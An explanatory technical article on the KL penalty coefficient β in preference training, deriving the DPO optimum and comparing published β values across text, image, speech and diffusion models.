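# Why KL penalty coefficients do not transfer between language, image and other generative models

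## What the KL penalty coefficient measures

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from a large collection of examples, such as web text, photographs or recorded speech, and then draws new examples from it. Because the model imitates both the good and the bad in its data, developers then use preference training to make it favour outputs that people like. They collect comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and they adjust the model to make outputs like the preferred ones more probable.

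Training a language model too hard towards an estimated reward can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The usual way to limit this is to penalise the distance between the model in training and a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward is accurate only for outputs like those it was learned from, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

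The penalty coefficient, β, sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of distance from the reference model. Developers use very different values of β for text and images, but we can't tell whether they disagree about how strong the penalty should be without knowing the units of reward and distance in each case.

### How the models generate

An ordinary, autoregressive language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and a sampler draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is the sum of their log-probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01 and log-likelihood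 −4.6. The log-likelihood is exact because the probabilities at each position add up to one by construction, and it can be computed in a single pass of the network over the finished response.

Most image models work differently, by turning noise into a picture. To train a diffusion model, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a real picture in many small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, often over hundreds of steps. (The diffusion literature also uses β for the amount of noise added in each step, which is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) A flow-matching model learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed in which any partly noisy picture should change. It generates a picture by starting from noise and following that velocity, which requires solving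 a differential equation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents these closely related methods as ways of learning one velocity field that carries noise to data.

Most image generators do this on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that represents the pixels. An encoder network converts the picture into a latent, the diffusion or flow model works entirely on latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into a picture. Statisticians use "latent variable" more broadly for any hidden quantity in a model, so the partly noisy pictures in a diffusion chain are also latent variables in that sense.

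The difference that matters for β is in the likelihoods. A diffusion model can reach the same picture along countless noisy paths, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them, which is infeasible to compute. Researchers usually compute a lower bound instead. The likelihood can be written as an average, over possible noisy versions of the picture, of something the model can compute. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, and ln 5 is 1.61, while the average of ln 1 and ln 9 is 1.10. Averaging the logarithms is feasible and gives a figure that never exceeds the true log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). How far it falls short depends on how well the noisy versions in the average match those the model would infer from the picture. That can't be computed either, so the size of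 the error is unknown.

Lai and colleagues accordingly class autoregressive models as having exact likelihoods and diffusion models as having only a bound. The differential equation behind a diffusion or flow-matching model does define a log-likelihood, which one can compute by tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes space. But this takes a great deal of computation for each image, and training through the whole trajectory can make the gradients vanish or explode. Preference training can therefore use exact log-likelihoods for language models but, in practice, not for diffusion or flow-matching models.

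### Divergence and the nat

The distance in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take a prompt to which a model can only answer "yes" or "no". The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and after training the model says "yes" with probability 0.9. For each answer, the log-ratio is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

- "yes": ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.588
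- "no": ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.609

The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios over the outputs of the trained model, so "yes" counts nine times as heavily as "no":

KL = 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats

Log-ratios calculated with natural logarithms are measured in nats. An output with a log-ratio of 1 nat is e (about 2.7) times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model. At 10 nats, it is about 22,000 times as probable. A single log-ratio is negative when the output is less probable under the trained model, but the average over the trained model's own outputs is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

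Lambert points out that KL is not a true distance, although researchers often call it "KL distance". For one thing, it is not symmetric, and exchanging the two models in the example gives 0.511 nats. In the direction used for the penalty, KL rises sharply when the model often produces outputs that the reference model hardly ever produced, and comparatively little when it stops producing some outputs. If a model goes from an even split to always saying "yes", the KL is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the reference model had said "yes" only once in a thousand times, the same behaviour would give a KL of 6.9 nats.

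Averaging over every possible response is infeasible for real outputs, so researchers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the model in training, computing the log-likelihood of each under both models, and averaging the differences. For text, the divergence over the whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. Rafailov and colleagues report this sum in their experiments.

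### The objective and its optimum

Write x for the prompt, y for the output, r(x, y) for the reward, p for the model in training and q for the reference model. Preference training with a penalty then aims to

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where the average runs over prompts and over the model's own outputs. Since β multiplies nats and the result has to come off a reward, β is an amount of reward per nat.

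This problem has an exact solution. The derivation below follows Rafailov and colleagues, and Lambert gives it in still smaller steps. The divergence is itself an average over the model's outputs, so both parts fit under a single average:

r(x, y) − β · log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )

Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the task into minimising the average of

log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) − r(x, y) / β

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). That leaves p divided by q · exp(r/β), which looks like a ratio of two probability distributions, except that the lower one does not add up to one. So let Z(x) be its total, the sum of q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible output y. Dividing by Z(x), and compensating for it outside, gives

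log( p(y|x) / ( q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) ) ) − log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on p, so training cannot change it. The average of the first term is now a KL divergence between p and another proper distribution. It cannot go below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two coincide. The best possible model is therefore

p⋆(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that everything adds up to one.

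In the earlier example, the reference model splits evenly between "yes" and "no". Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. With β = 1, the weight of "yes" grows by a factor of 2.7, and after rescaling its probability is 73%. The expected reward is then 0.731, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.111 nats leaves 0.620. Staying at the reference would leave 0.5, and always saying "yes" would leave 0.307. The optimal probability of "yes" is 99.995% at β = 0.1 and 52.5% at β = 10, so the model stays closer to the reference as β grows. Lai and colleagues note that at small values variety falls and the model becomes more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward, while at large values it can gain little reward.

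If one output's reward is 1 higher than another's for the same prompt, its log-ratio at the optimum is exactly 1/β nats higher.

### From preferences to a loss

So far the reward has had no scale of its own. Comparisons supply one through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a score, and sets the probability that people prefer output a to output b at

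P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / ( exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)) ) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference of the two scores counts. That difference is the log-odds of the preference, or preference logit. A logit of 0 means an even split, 1 means that 73% prefer a, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Once developers fit rewards to comparisons in this way, a unit of reward is a unit of preference logit.

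The older procedure fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then optimises the penalised objective by reinforcement learning, with the generative model producing outputs and the reward model scoring them. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both the reward model and the sampling. It runs the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

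r(x, y) = β · log( p⋆(y|x) / q(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible output. For responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10^470 terms. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of rewards. For the preferred output a and the rejected output b,

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β · log( p⋆(a|x) / q(a|x) ) + β · log Z(x) − β · log( p⋆(b|x) / q(b|x) ) − β · log Z(x)

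Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β · log Z(x), and the two terms cancel. What remains contains only log-ratios. Put the model in training, p, in the place of the unknown optimum p⋆, ask that it make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β · ( log( p(a|x) / q(a|x) ) − log( p(b|x) / q(b|x) ) ) )

For a language model this takes four numbers, the log-likelihoods of two responses under two models, and all four are exact.

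Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written in this form using some model p, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect preferences, provided the reference model gives every output some probability. The proof holds for any positive β. A flexible enough model can therefore fit the same preferences equally well at β = 0.1 and at β = 5, but it moves a different distance from the reference model in each case.

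### The coefficient as an exchange rate

Inside the DPO loss, β multiplies a single quantity, the log-ratio of the preferred output minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. Call this the log-ratio gap. It is in nats, and the product is a preference logit:

preference logit = β × log-ratio gap

So β converts nats to logits. If the gap is 10 nats and β is 0.1, the logit is 1, and the model in effect predicts that 73% of people prefer the first output. Dividing the logit by β gives the gap, in nats, required to express a preference of a given strength. The table lists this gap for the β values that Rafailov and colleagues used in their experiments.

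| β | Gap for a 73% preference (nats) | Gap for 90% (nats) | Gap for 99% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 43.9 | 91.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22.0 | 46.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

KL divergence is an average over the outputs the model now produces, while the gap on a training pair concerns two particular outputs, which the model may never produce. A gap of 10 nats is therefore different from a KL divergence of 10 nats. The gap also doesn't determine how the probability of either output changed. The preferred output may have become 148 times more probable and the rejected one 148 times less probable (5 nats up and 5 down), or both may have become less probable, the preferred one by 5 nats and the rejected one by 15. Lambert notes that the second pattern is common in DPO.

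Some papers describe β the other way round. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SP²DPO* that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones anchor the model more tightly to the reference. This is backwards for the optimum, as the table shows, but it fits the first steps of training. The gradient of the loss contains the factor β · σ(−β × gap), which equals β/2 at the start, when the gap is zero, so a larger β makes the gradient larger. The factor fades once β times the gap reaches a few units, so the gradient also fades sooner when β is larger.

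The derivation also applies when the output y is a picture or a sound clip, in which case the sum in Z(x) becomes an integral and the probabilities become densities. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 changes every density, but it changes both models' densities by the same factor. That factor cancels in the ratio, so the log-ratio is in nats whatever the data are. Rafailov and colleagues named generative models for other kinds of output as a future use of the method. If image models had exact likelihoods, and people were as decisive about pairs of pictures as about pairs of texts, β = 0.1 would correspond to the same gap in nats for both, and nothing in the formula would require a different β for each kind of output. However, Lambert says the best value depends on the model and the data, so β may still need tuning within each kind of output as well as between them.

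For language models, β is often about 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, while for image diffusion models it is in the thousands. The two values are not directly comparable because diffusion models use a difference of squared denoising errors in place of the log-ratio. If β = 5,000 multiplied a log-ratio, a gap of 0.0002 nats would express a 73% preference, so the preferred image would need to gain only 0.02% in probability relative to the rejected one. A model held that close to its reference would produce practically the same images, and there would be little point in training it. The larger β therefore probably doesn't mean that people want image models to move tens of thousands of times less than language models. Finding out how much of the discrepancy comes from the substitution, and how much from the rewards, the size of the outputs and the training itself, requires converting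 the published values into common units.

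## The coefficients in use for text, images and other outputs

Many developers of language models still set the KL coefficient β to 0.1, as Rafailov and colleagues did in 2023. VeOmni's *Qwen3 DPO training guide* uses this value to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small text model from Alibaba, on pairs of ranked chatbot answers. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao et al., 2025) also uses 0.1, although its models generate text by diffusion. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) sets β to 5 for a conventional left-to-right mathematics model.

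The values for image diffusion are mostly far larger than those for language. In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) give 2,500 as an example and describe it as far beyond the range for language, though they settled on 250 and 500 in their experiments. VeRL-Omni is a software framework for training models that produce or interpret images, video and audio. Its *Config Explanation* lists a default of 2,000 for diffusion models and 0.1 for models such as Qwen3-Omni, which takes images, video and audio as prompts and learns from pairs of text answers. In VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO*, the recipe for the image model Qwen-Image lowers the 2,000 to 100. For speech, *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a best value of 1,600.

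Some coefficients for images are small, however. *AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.1 for a model that generates pictures one token at a time. VeRL-Omni has a default of 0.001 for diffusion models trained with online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on outputs it has just generated. The penalty is off unless the user turns it on.

These coefficients multiply different quantities. For diffusion models, β multiplies denoising errors, which are squared differences between a model's prediction and its training target. The error gap is the trained model's error on the preferred image minus the reference model's error on it, minus the same difference for the rejected image. The gap is negative when training has favoured the preferred image, so the loss reverses its sign.

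| Model | Output | Method | β | What β multiplies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Text | DPO | 0.1 | Log-ratio gap, summed over tokens | VeOmni |
| LLaDA2.0 | Text | DPO with an ELBO | 0.1 | Gap in ELBO differences, summed over tokens | Bie and colleagues |
| Limite 1B | Text | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | Gap in mean log-ratio per token | Prignano and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Omni | Text | DPO | 0.1 (default) | Log-ratio gap, summed over tokens | VeRL-Omni |
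| LlamaGen | Images | Online reinforcement learning | 0.1 | KL at each token, averaged over the image | Yuan and colleagues |
| Image diffusion in general | Images | DPO | 2,500 (example) | Error gap | Li and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Images | Linear-DPO | 250 | Error gap | Li and colleagues |
| SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Images | Linear-DPO | 500 | Error gap | Li and colleagues |
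| Any diffusion model | Images, video, audio | DPO | 2,000 (default) | Half the error gap | VeRL-Omni |
| Qwen-Image | Images | DPO on newly generated pairs | 100 | Half the error gap | VeRL-Omni |
| Any diffusion model | Images, video, audio | Online reinforcement learning | 0.001 (default, off) | KL at each denoising step | VeRL-Omni |
| Autoregressive diffusion model | Speech | DPO | 1,600 | Probably the error gap | *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models* |

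The values of β for image models alone range from 0.001 to 2,500, a factor of 2.5 million. The usual comparison, between 0.1 for text and 2,500 for image diffusion, spans a factor of only 25,000. Knowing that a model generates images is therefore very little help in predicting its β.

The figures from Li and colleagues are scaled coefficients, written β̄, which combine β with the number of noise steps in training (1,000 in their example) and a weighting. VeRL-Omni's formula also has no separate term for the step count, so its β has to account for it. Several of the other values are software defaults, which show what people commonly run but not necessarily what works best.

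### Text with other objectives

LLaDA2.0 is a pair of language models from Ant Group, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. These models learn to fill in blanks, whereas an image diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training hides random tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the visible ones. To write an answer, the model starts with a block of 32 blanks, fills them in over several passes and moves on to the next block.

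Masked diffusion language models, like image diffusion models, lack exact likelihoods, so Bie and colleagues use an evidence lower bound (ELBO) in the DPO loss. To estimate it, they hide a random share of the answer's tokens, add up the model's log-probabilities for the correct tokens in those positions, and scale the sum to account for the tokens left visible. Under the simplest masking schedule, if they hide 100 tokens of a 400-token answer, they multiply the sum by four. They subtract the reference model's ELBO from the trained model's and use the result in place of the log-ratio. They trained with β at 0.1 on 1.5 million preference pairs covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

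This ELBO is still a sum of token log-probabilities, in nats and about the same size as the log-likelihood, so a β of 0.1 means roughly what it means for an ordinary language model. Lacking an exact likelihood therefore does not by itself require a β in the thousands.

It is uncertain how closely the two penalties agree. Bie and colleagues estimate each ELBO from a single random choice of hidden tokens, so the estimates are noisy. The difference between two lower bounds can also be larger or smaller than the true log-ratio. Bie and colleagues built LLaDA2.0 by converting ordinary autoregressive models, so they may have kept the setting customary for those models.

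Limite 1B has exact likelihoods, yet its β is fifty times larger. Prignano and colleagues average the log-ratio over the tokens of each response instead of summing it, so that the preference signal doesn't favour shorter or longer responses. The average is much smaller than the sum, so β has to be larger to give the same preference logit. For responses longer than 50 tokens, the larger β only partly offsets the effect of averaging.

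The preference data differ too. Prignano and colleagues trained on solutions to math problems. The preferred solutions came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Such pairs are probably easier to tell apart than two answers from comparable chatbots, which could also affect the best β. But both cases involve text and exact likelihoods, so a fiftyfold difference in β can arise without a change of modality or a diffusion model.

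### Pictures made of tokens, and prompts made of pictures

LlamaGen generates images the way a language model generates text. An encoder turns a picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list of 16,384, and a network with the architecture of Meta's Llama language models learns to predict them one after another. A decoder turns the finished sequence back into pixels. As with text, the log-likelihood of the sequence can be computed exactly.

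Yuan and colleagues trained LlamaGen with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method developed for language models. The model generates eight images for each text prompt or image category, and other models score them for visual quality, realism and how well they match the request. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average images more probable.

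The penalty works token by token. Let r be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's probability for it. The estimated KL is then

r − ln r − 1

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, r is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193 nats. The estimate is never negative for any token, and its average over tokens drawn from the trained model equals the KL divergence. Yuan and colleagues multiply it by 0.1 and average over the picture's tokens.

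This resembles the averaging in Limite 1B but affects β differently. GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty by the number of tokens, so the balance between them does not change. With a coefficient of 0.1, one nat of KL divergence over the whole picture therefore offsets a gain of roughly 0.1 standard deviations in the score.

At this β, the Inception Score of the smallest version of the model at 256 × 256 pixels rose from 193.6 to 211.7. This automatic measure is higher for recognisable and varied pictures. Recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real pictures the model covers, fell from 0.46 to 0.40. An image model with exact token likelihoods can therefore train usefully with a coefficient from the language range.

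The match with DPO's 0.1 is partly a coincidence. GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations and DPO measures them in preference logits, so a penalty of 0.1 per nat doesn't mean the same in both. Yuan and colleagues may also have taken the value, along with the method, from work on language models. It would be more informative to train LlamaGen and a text model with DPO, tune β for each, and compare the results.

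Qwen3-Omni allows a comparison in which the prompts change and the output remains text. The recipe in VeRL-Omni's *DPO Training* updates only the model's component that writes text and freezes the ones that produce speech or process images and sound. Each training example pairs a prompt containing an image, a video or an audio recording with a preferred and a rejected answer.

The recipe's documentation doesn't specify a β, so the default of 0.1 applies unless the launch script overrides it. VeRL-Omni lists a typical range of about 0.01 to 0.5 for autoregressive models. After training, the model ranked the preferred answer higher in 90.7% of held-out pairs, with an average reward margin of 0.843. If that margin is β times the log-ratio gap, as is usual in DPO, and β was 0.1, the average gap was 8.4 nats.

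The prompts need not change β, because the log-ratio covers only the tokens of the answer, however many pictures or minutes of sound came before it. The recipe can't show what β would suit a model that generates video or audio. Its default is weak evidence even for text answers, because nobody compared it with other values.

### Diffusion models with different coefficients

Some speech models also use diffusion, so they can be compared with diffusion models for other modalities. The text-to-speech model in *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models* generates speech in sequence, as a language model does with text, but uses diffusion to produce each piece. Such models sometimes drop or insert words when a text is complicated or repetitive, and the researchers used DPO to reduce these mistakes.

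The experiments covered β from 200 to 6,400. At 400 and below, the character error rate rose within 300 training steps, which fits the idea that a small β lets the model move too far from the original. The best result, a 25% reduction in the error rate, came at a β of 1,600 after 9,000 steps. In a small listening test, the trained model performed similarly to the original.

A speech model needed a coefficient in the thousands and the image model LlamaGen did not, which suggests that large coefficients come with the diffusion loss, whatever the model generates. The speech model's 1,600 may be close to VeRL-Omni's 2,000 for images only by chance, because the size of the error gap depends on how many numbers represent each output and on whether the software adds or averages over them.

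Diffusion losses also differ in how they use the coefficient. In ordinary DPO for diffusion, β̄ sets both the size of the gradient and how soon it fades, as β does for text. Li and colleagues changed the loss so that β̄ no longer sets the gradient's size, and the gradient fades along a straight line, cut off at both ends, instead of a logistic curve. Their values of 250 and 500 are therefore not direct replacements for the 2,500 they quote.

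Within their own method, they tried five values of β̄ on three image models. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-matching model, an automatic estimate of human preference gave these scores:

| β̄ | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12.25 | 12.49 | 12.78 | 12.67 | 12.39 |

The best value for SDXL, a diffusion model, was also 500. For the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 it was 250, but scores fell at 500 and rose again at 1,000, so the optimum may be partly noise. On this evidence, switching from diffusion to flow matching made little difference to the best coefficient. The test is rough, however, because neighbouring values differ by a factor of two or more and Li and colleagues used different preference data for the flow-matching model.

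The difference is larger within VeRL-Omni, which uses the same formula, β/2 times the error gap, but sets β to 2,000 by default and to 100 for Qwen-Image. In the Qwen-Image recipe, the model generates 16 pictures for each prompt. A vision-language model reads the lettering in each picture, a score measures how well the lettering matches the request, and the best and worst pictures become the training pair.

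VeRL-Omni also has a recipe for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The documentation gives no β for this recipe, so β would be 2,000 unless the script sets another value. To prepare the pairs in advance, a frozen model generates four pictures for each prompt, and a general-purpose reward model chooses the best and the worst.

The modality and the formula are the same in both cases, so neither can account for this twentyfold difference. But the image model, the reward, the number of candidates and the age of the pairs all change at once, and the documentation doesn't explain the choice of 100. The 2,000 is a single default for image, video and audio diffusion, so it may not have been tuned for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

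The lower value may be partly due to the reward. A check on whether the lettering is correct probably stays reliable further from the reference model than a learned estimate of which picture people would like, so the developers could use a weaker penalty.

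## Reward scale, preference data and the reference model

The best β also varies among ordinary language models, even though their likelihoods are exact, partly because rewards have no natural unit. A scoring program may mark answers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and β has to change with the scale.

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c, and multiplies β by c as well. The objective becomes

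average of c · r(x, y) − c · β · KL(p ‖ q) = c · ( average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ q) )

Multiplying both the reward r and β by a positive constant c multiplies every model's score by c, so the same model still scores highest. The formula for the optimum also shows this, because it contains only the ratio r/β, in which c cancels. A β of 0.1 for rewards from 0 to 1 is therefore equivalent to a β of 10 for rewards from 0 to 100. A developer who switched to the larger scale and left β at 0.1 would make the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the reward.

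### How far the optimum lies from the reference model

For a given β, the distance depends on how much the rewards vary. Write t for 1/β, and p_t for the best model at that value. Each output's log-ratio is t · r − log Z(t), and averaging over the model's own outputs gives

KL = t · m(t) − log Z(t)

where m(t) is the model's average reward. Differentiating the sum that defines Z shows that the slope of log Z(t) is m(t), and that the slope of m(t) is v(t), the variance of the reward over the outputs of p_t. By the product rule, the slope of the KL divergence is then

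m(t) + t · v(t) − m(t) = t · v(t)

The divergence is zero at t = 0, where the model equals the reference. If the variance stays close to its value under the reference model, Var(r), adding up the slope from 0 to 1/β gives

KL ≈ Var(r) / (2β²)

This is exact if the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution, because reweighting a normal distribution by exp(t · r) shifts its mean but does not change its variance. With a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats at β = 1 and 50 nats at β = 0.1. The average reward rises by Var(r)/β, which is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1.

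A rise of ten standard deviations requires outputs that the reference model would produce about once in 10^23 attempts. Most real scores have a maximum, so the formula gives too high a value when β is small. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the reference model gives each answer half the time and the rewards are 1 and 0, so the variance is 0.25. At β = 1 the formula gives 0.125 nats, close to the true 0.111. At β = 0.1 it gives 12.5 nats, but even a model that always outputs "yes" is only 0.69 nats from the reference.

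Where the formula does hold, doubling the standard deviation of the reward quadruples the divergence, unless the developer also doubles β. (If the developer fixes the divergence instead, the optimum has the same form and the limit determines β, as Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024).)

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same variance term for the KL divergence with the two models exchanged, which agrees with the usual direction when the shift is small. In an experiment that fits this result, they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models on answers that people had written and voted on, weighting each answer by exp(λs), where s is its vote score in standard deviations from the average for that question. The models assigned less probability to unseen human answers as λ moved from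 0 towards 1, and also as it moved from 0 towards −1, which favours unpopular answers. Shuffling the weights at random lowered that probability at least as much. So the distance grows as the weights become more unequal, whether or not the reward is any good.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO, the method used for LlamaGen, removes the reward's unit by dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation. The rescaled rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so β is the number of standard deviations that offset one nat of KL divergence. The variance formula becomes 1/(2β²), so β = 0.1 implies a KL divergence of 50 nats for any normally distributed reward. A developer can change the reward scale from 0–1 to 0–100 without changing β.

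But the penalty now varies when measured in the original reward units. If s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the penalty for one nat is β · s in those units. Take a mathematics problem with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model is right half the time, s is 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the penalty per nat is 0.05. When it is right 99% of the time, s is about 0.1 and the penalty per nat is 0.01, five times weaker with the same β. At that success rate, however, 92% of groups of eight would contain no wrong answers. Their rewards don't vary, so they give no reward signal and only the penalty has any effect.

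To convert GRPO's β into DPO's units, preference logits per nat, we need to know how many logits equal one standard deviation of reward. If one standard deviation equals two logits, a GRPO coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a DPO coefficient of 0.2.

### When the reward model changes

Some online methods do not normalise the reward. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method in which a separate reward model scores the outputs, and did not normalise the scores. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 2, and trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. They tried β values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05.

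They settled on a β of 0.05 with the 13B reward model and 0.0325 with the 70B one. With the smaller reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β fell. Performance held up better at low β with the larger one, which also produced a slightly better model, averaging 62.8 over eleven benchmarks against 62.2. The difference was larger on grade-school mathematics, at 58% against 53%.

Ivison and colleagues attribute the lower β to larger reward models being harder to exploit. Reward scale could also be involved, since 0.0325 would be the expected value if the 70B model's scores had 65% of the spread of the 13B model's. Ivison and colleagues note that reward models can have very different output ranges, but they found their PPO runs fairly robust to this. A more accurate reward model would also probably separate good and bad answers by more, which calls for a larger β. Their explanation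 is therefore more likely, and it means that converting rewards into common units would not be enough to make β transfer, because the best value also depends on how far the reward can be trusted.

The best β also depends on the test. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, scores were highest at the lowest β plotted. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them raised the scores that GPT-4 gave, while mathematics scores fell.

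### Labels that always agree

DPO has no separate reward to rescale, so the scale comes from how decisive the preference labels are. At the same β, fitting a 95% preference takes about three times the log-ratio gap of a 73% preference.

If everyone prefers the same output in a pair, no finite logit minimizes the DPO loss. The loss is −log σ(β × gap), where β × gap is the logit. It is 0.0067 at a logit of 5 and 0.000045 at a logit of 10, and it keeps falling as the logit grows. With a larger β, the model reaches any given logit at a smaller gap, but at the optimum the rejected output has zero probability whatever β is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

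It applies even when people disagree, because the data may not show the disagreement. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer. Three people chosen at random will all prefer it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. In practice, the gap is limited because developers stop training before it becomes very large, and because a network can't fit all the conflicting labels on many similar pairs. Azar and colleagues add that separate reward models are usually underfitted, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the model. DPO loses this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

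Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which takes an output's probability of winning a comparison as its reward, in place of the log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. The loss for one pair is

loss = ( log-ratio gap − 1/(2β) )²

The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β) nats and rises if the gap widens further. Take two outputs that the reference model produces equally often, one of which always wins. IPO gives the winner a probability of 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum is 100% at all three. Azar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained toy models with three possible outputs for 18,000 steps. DPO converged on the top-ranked output at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

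The same β therefore has different effects in the two methods. At β = 0.1, the target gap in IPO is 5 nats for every pair, while in DPO it is 10 nats for a pair with a 73% preference and unbounded for a unanimous one. Notation can also differ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the weight on the KL term in IPO as 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two outputs in a pair but, like DPO, doesn't limit how much probability moves to outputs outside the data, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Suppose the reference model gives outputs a and b 49.95% each and a third output, c, 0.1%. The data contain only comparisons between a and b, and a always wins. With β at 0.5, the target gap is 1 nat. A model with 73.1% on a and 26.9% on b meets the target at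 a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. A model with 7.3% on a, 2.7% on b and 90% on c also meets it, but at 5.9 nats. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the divergence can be unbounded when the comparisons don't cover all the outputs.

### Close pairs and easy pairs

Preference pairs also differ in how hard it is to tell the two answers apart. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the best β, using three versions of Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains about 170,000 dialogues with an assistant. The "low gap" version kept the original pairs, in which both answers are usually reasonable. The "high gap" version replaced each rejected answer with one from a small fine-tuned language model, Pythia-2.8B. The third version mixed the two equally. The researchers trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters for one pass through the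 data, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred ones in the test set.

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the close pairs, but a larger β tended to improve it on the easy pairs. Wu and colleagues explain that close pairs carry more information and justify larger updates, while easy pairs lead to overfitting when β is low. This agrees with Azar and colleagues' argument, because an easy pair has a near-certain winner and the gap between its two answers can keep growing. But the replacement answers in the easy pairs came from a model much like the ones in training, so these pairs also taught the models to avoid their own typical style, which might by itself change the best β.

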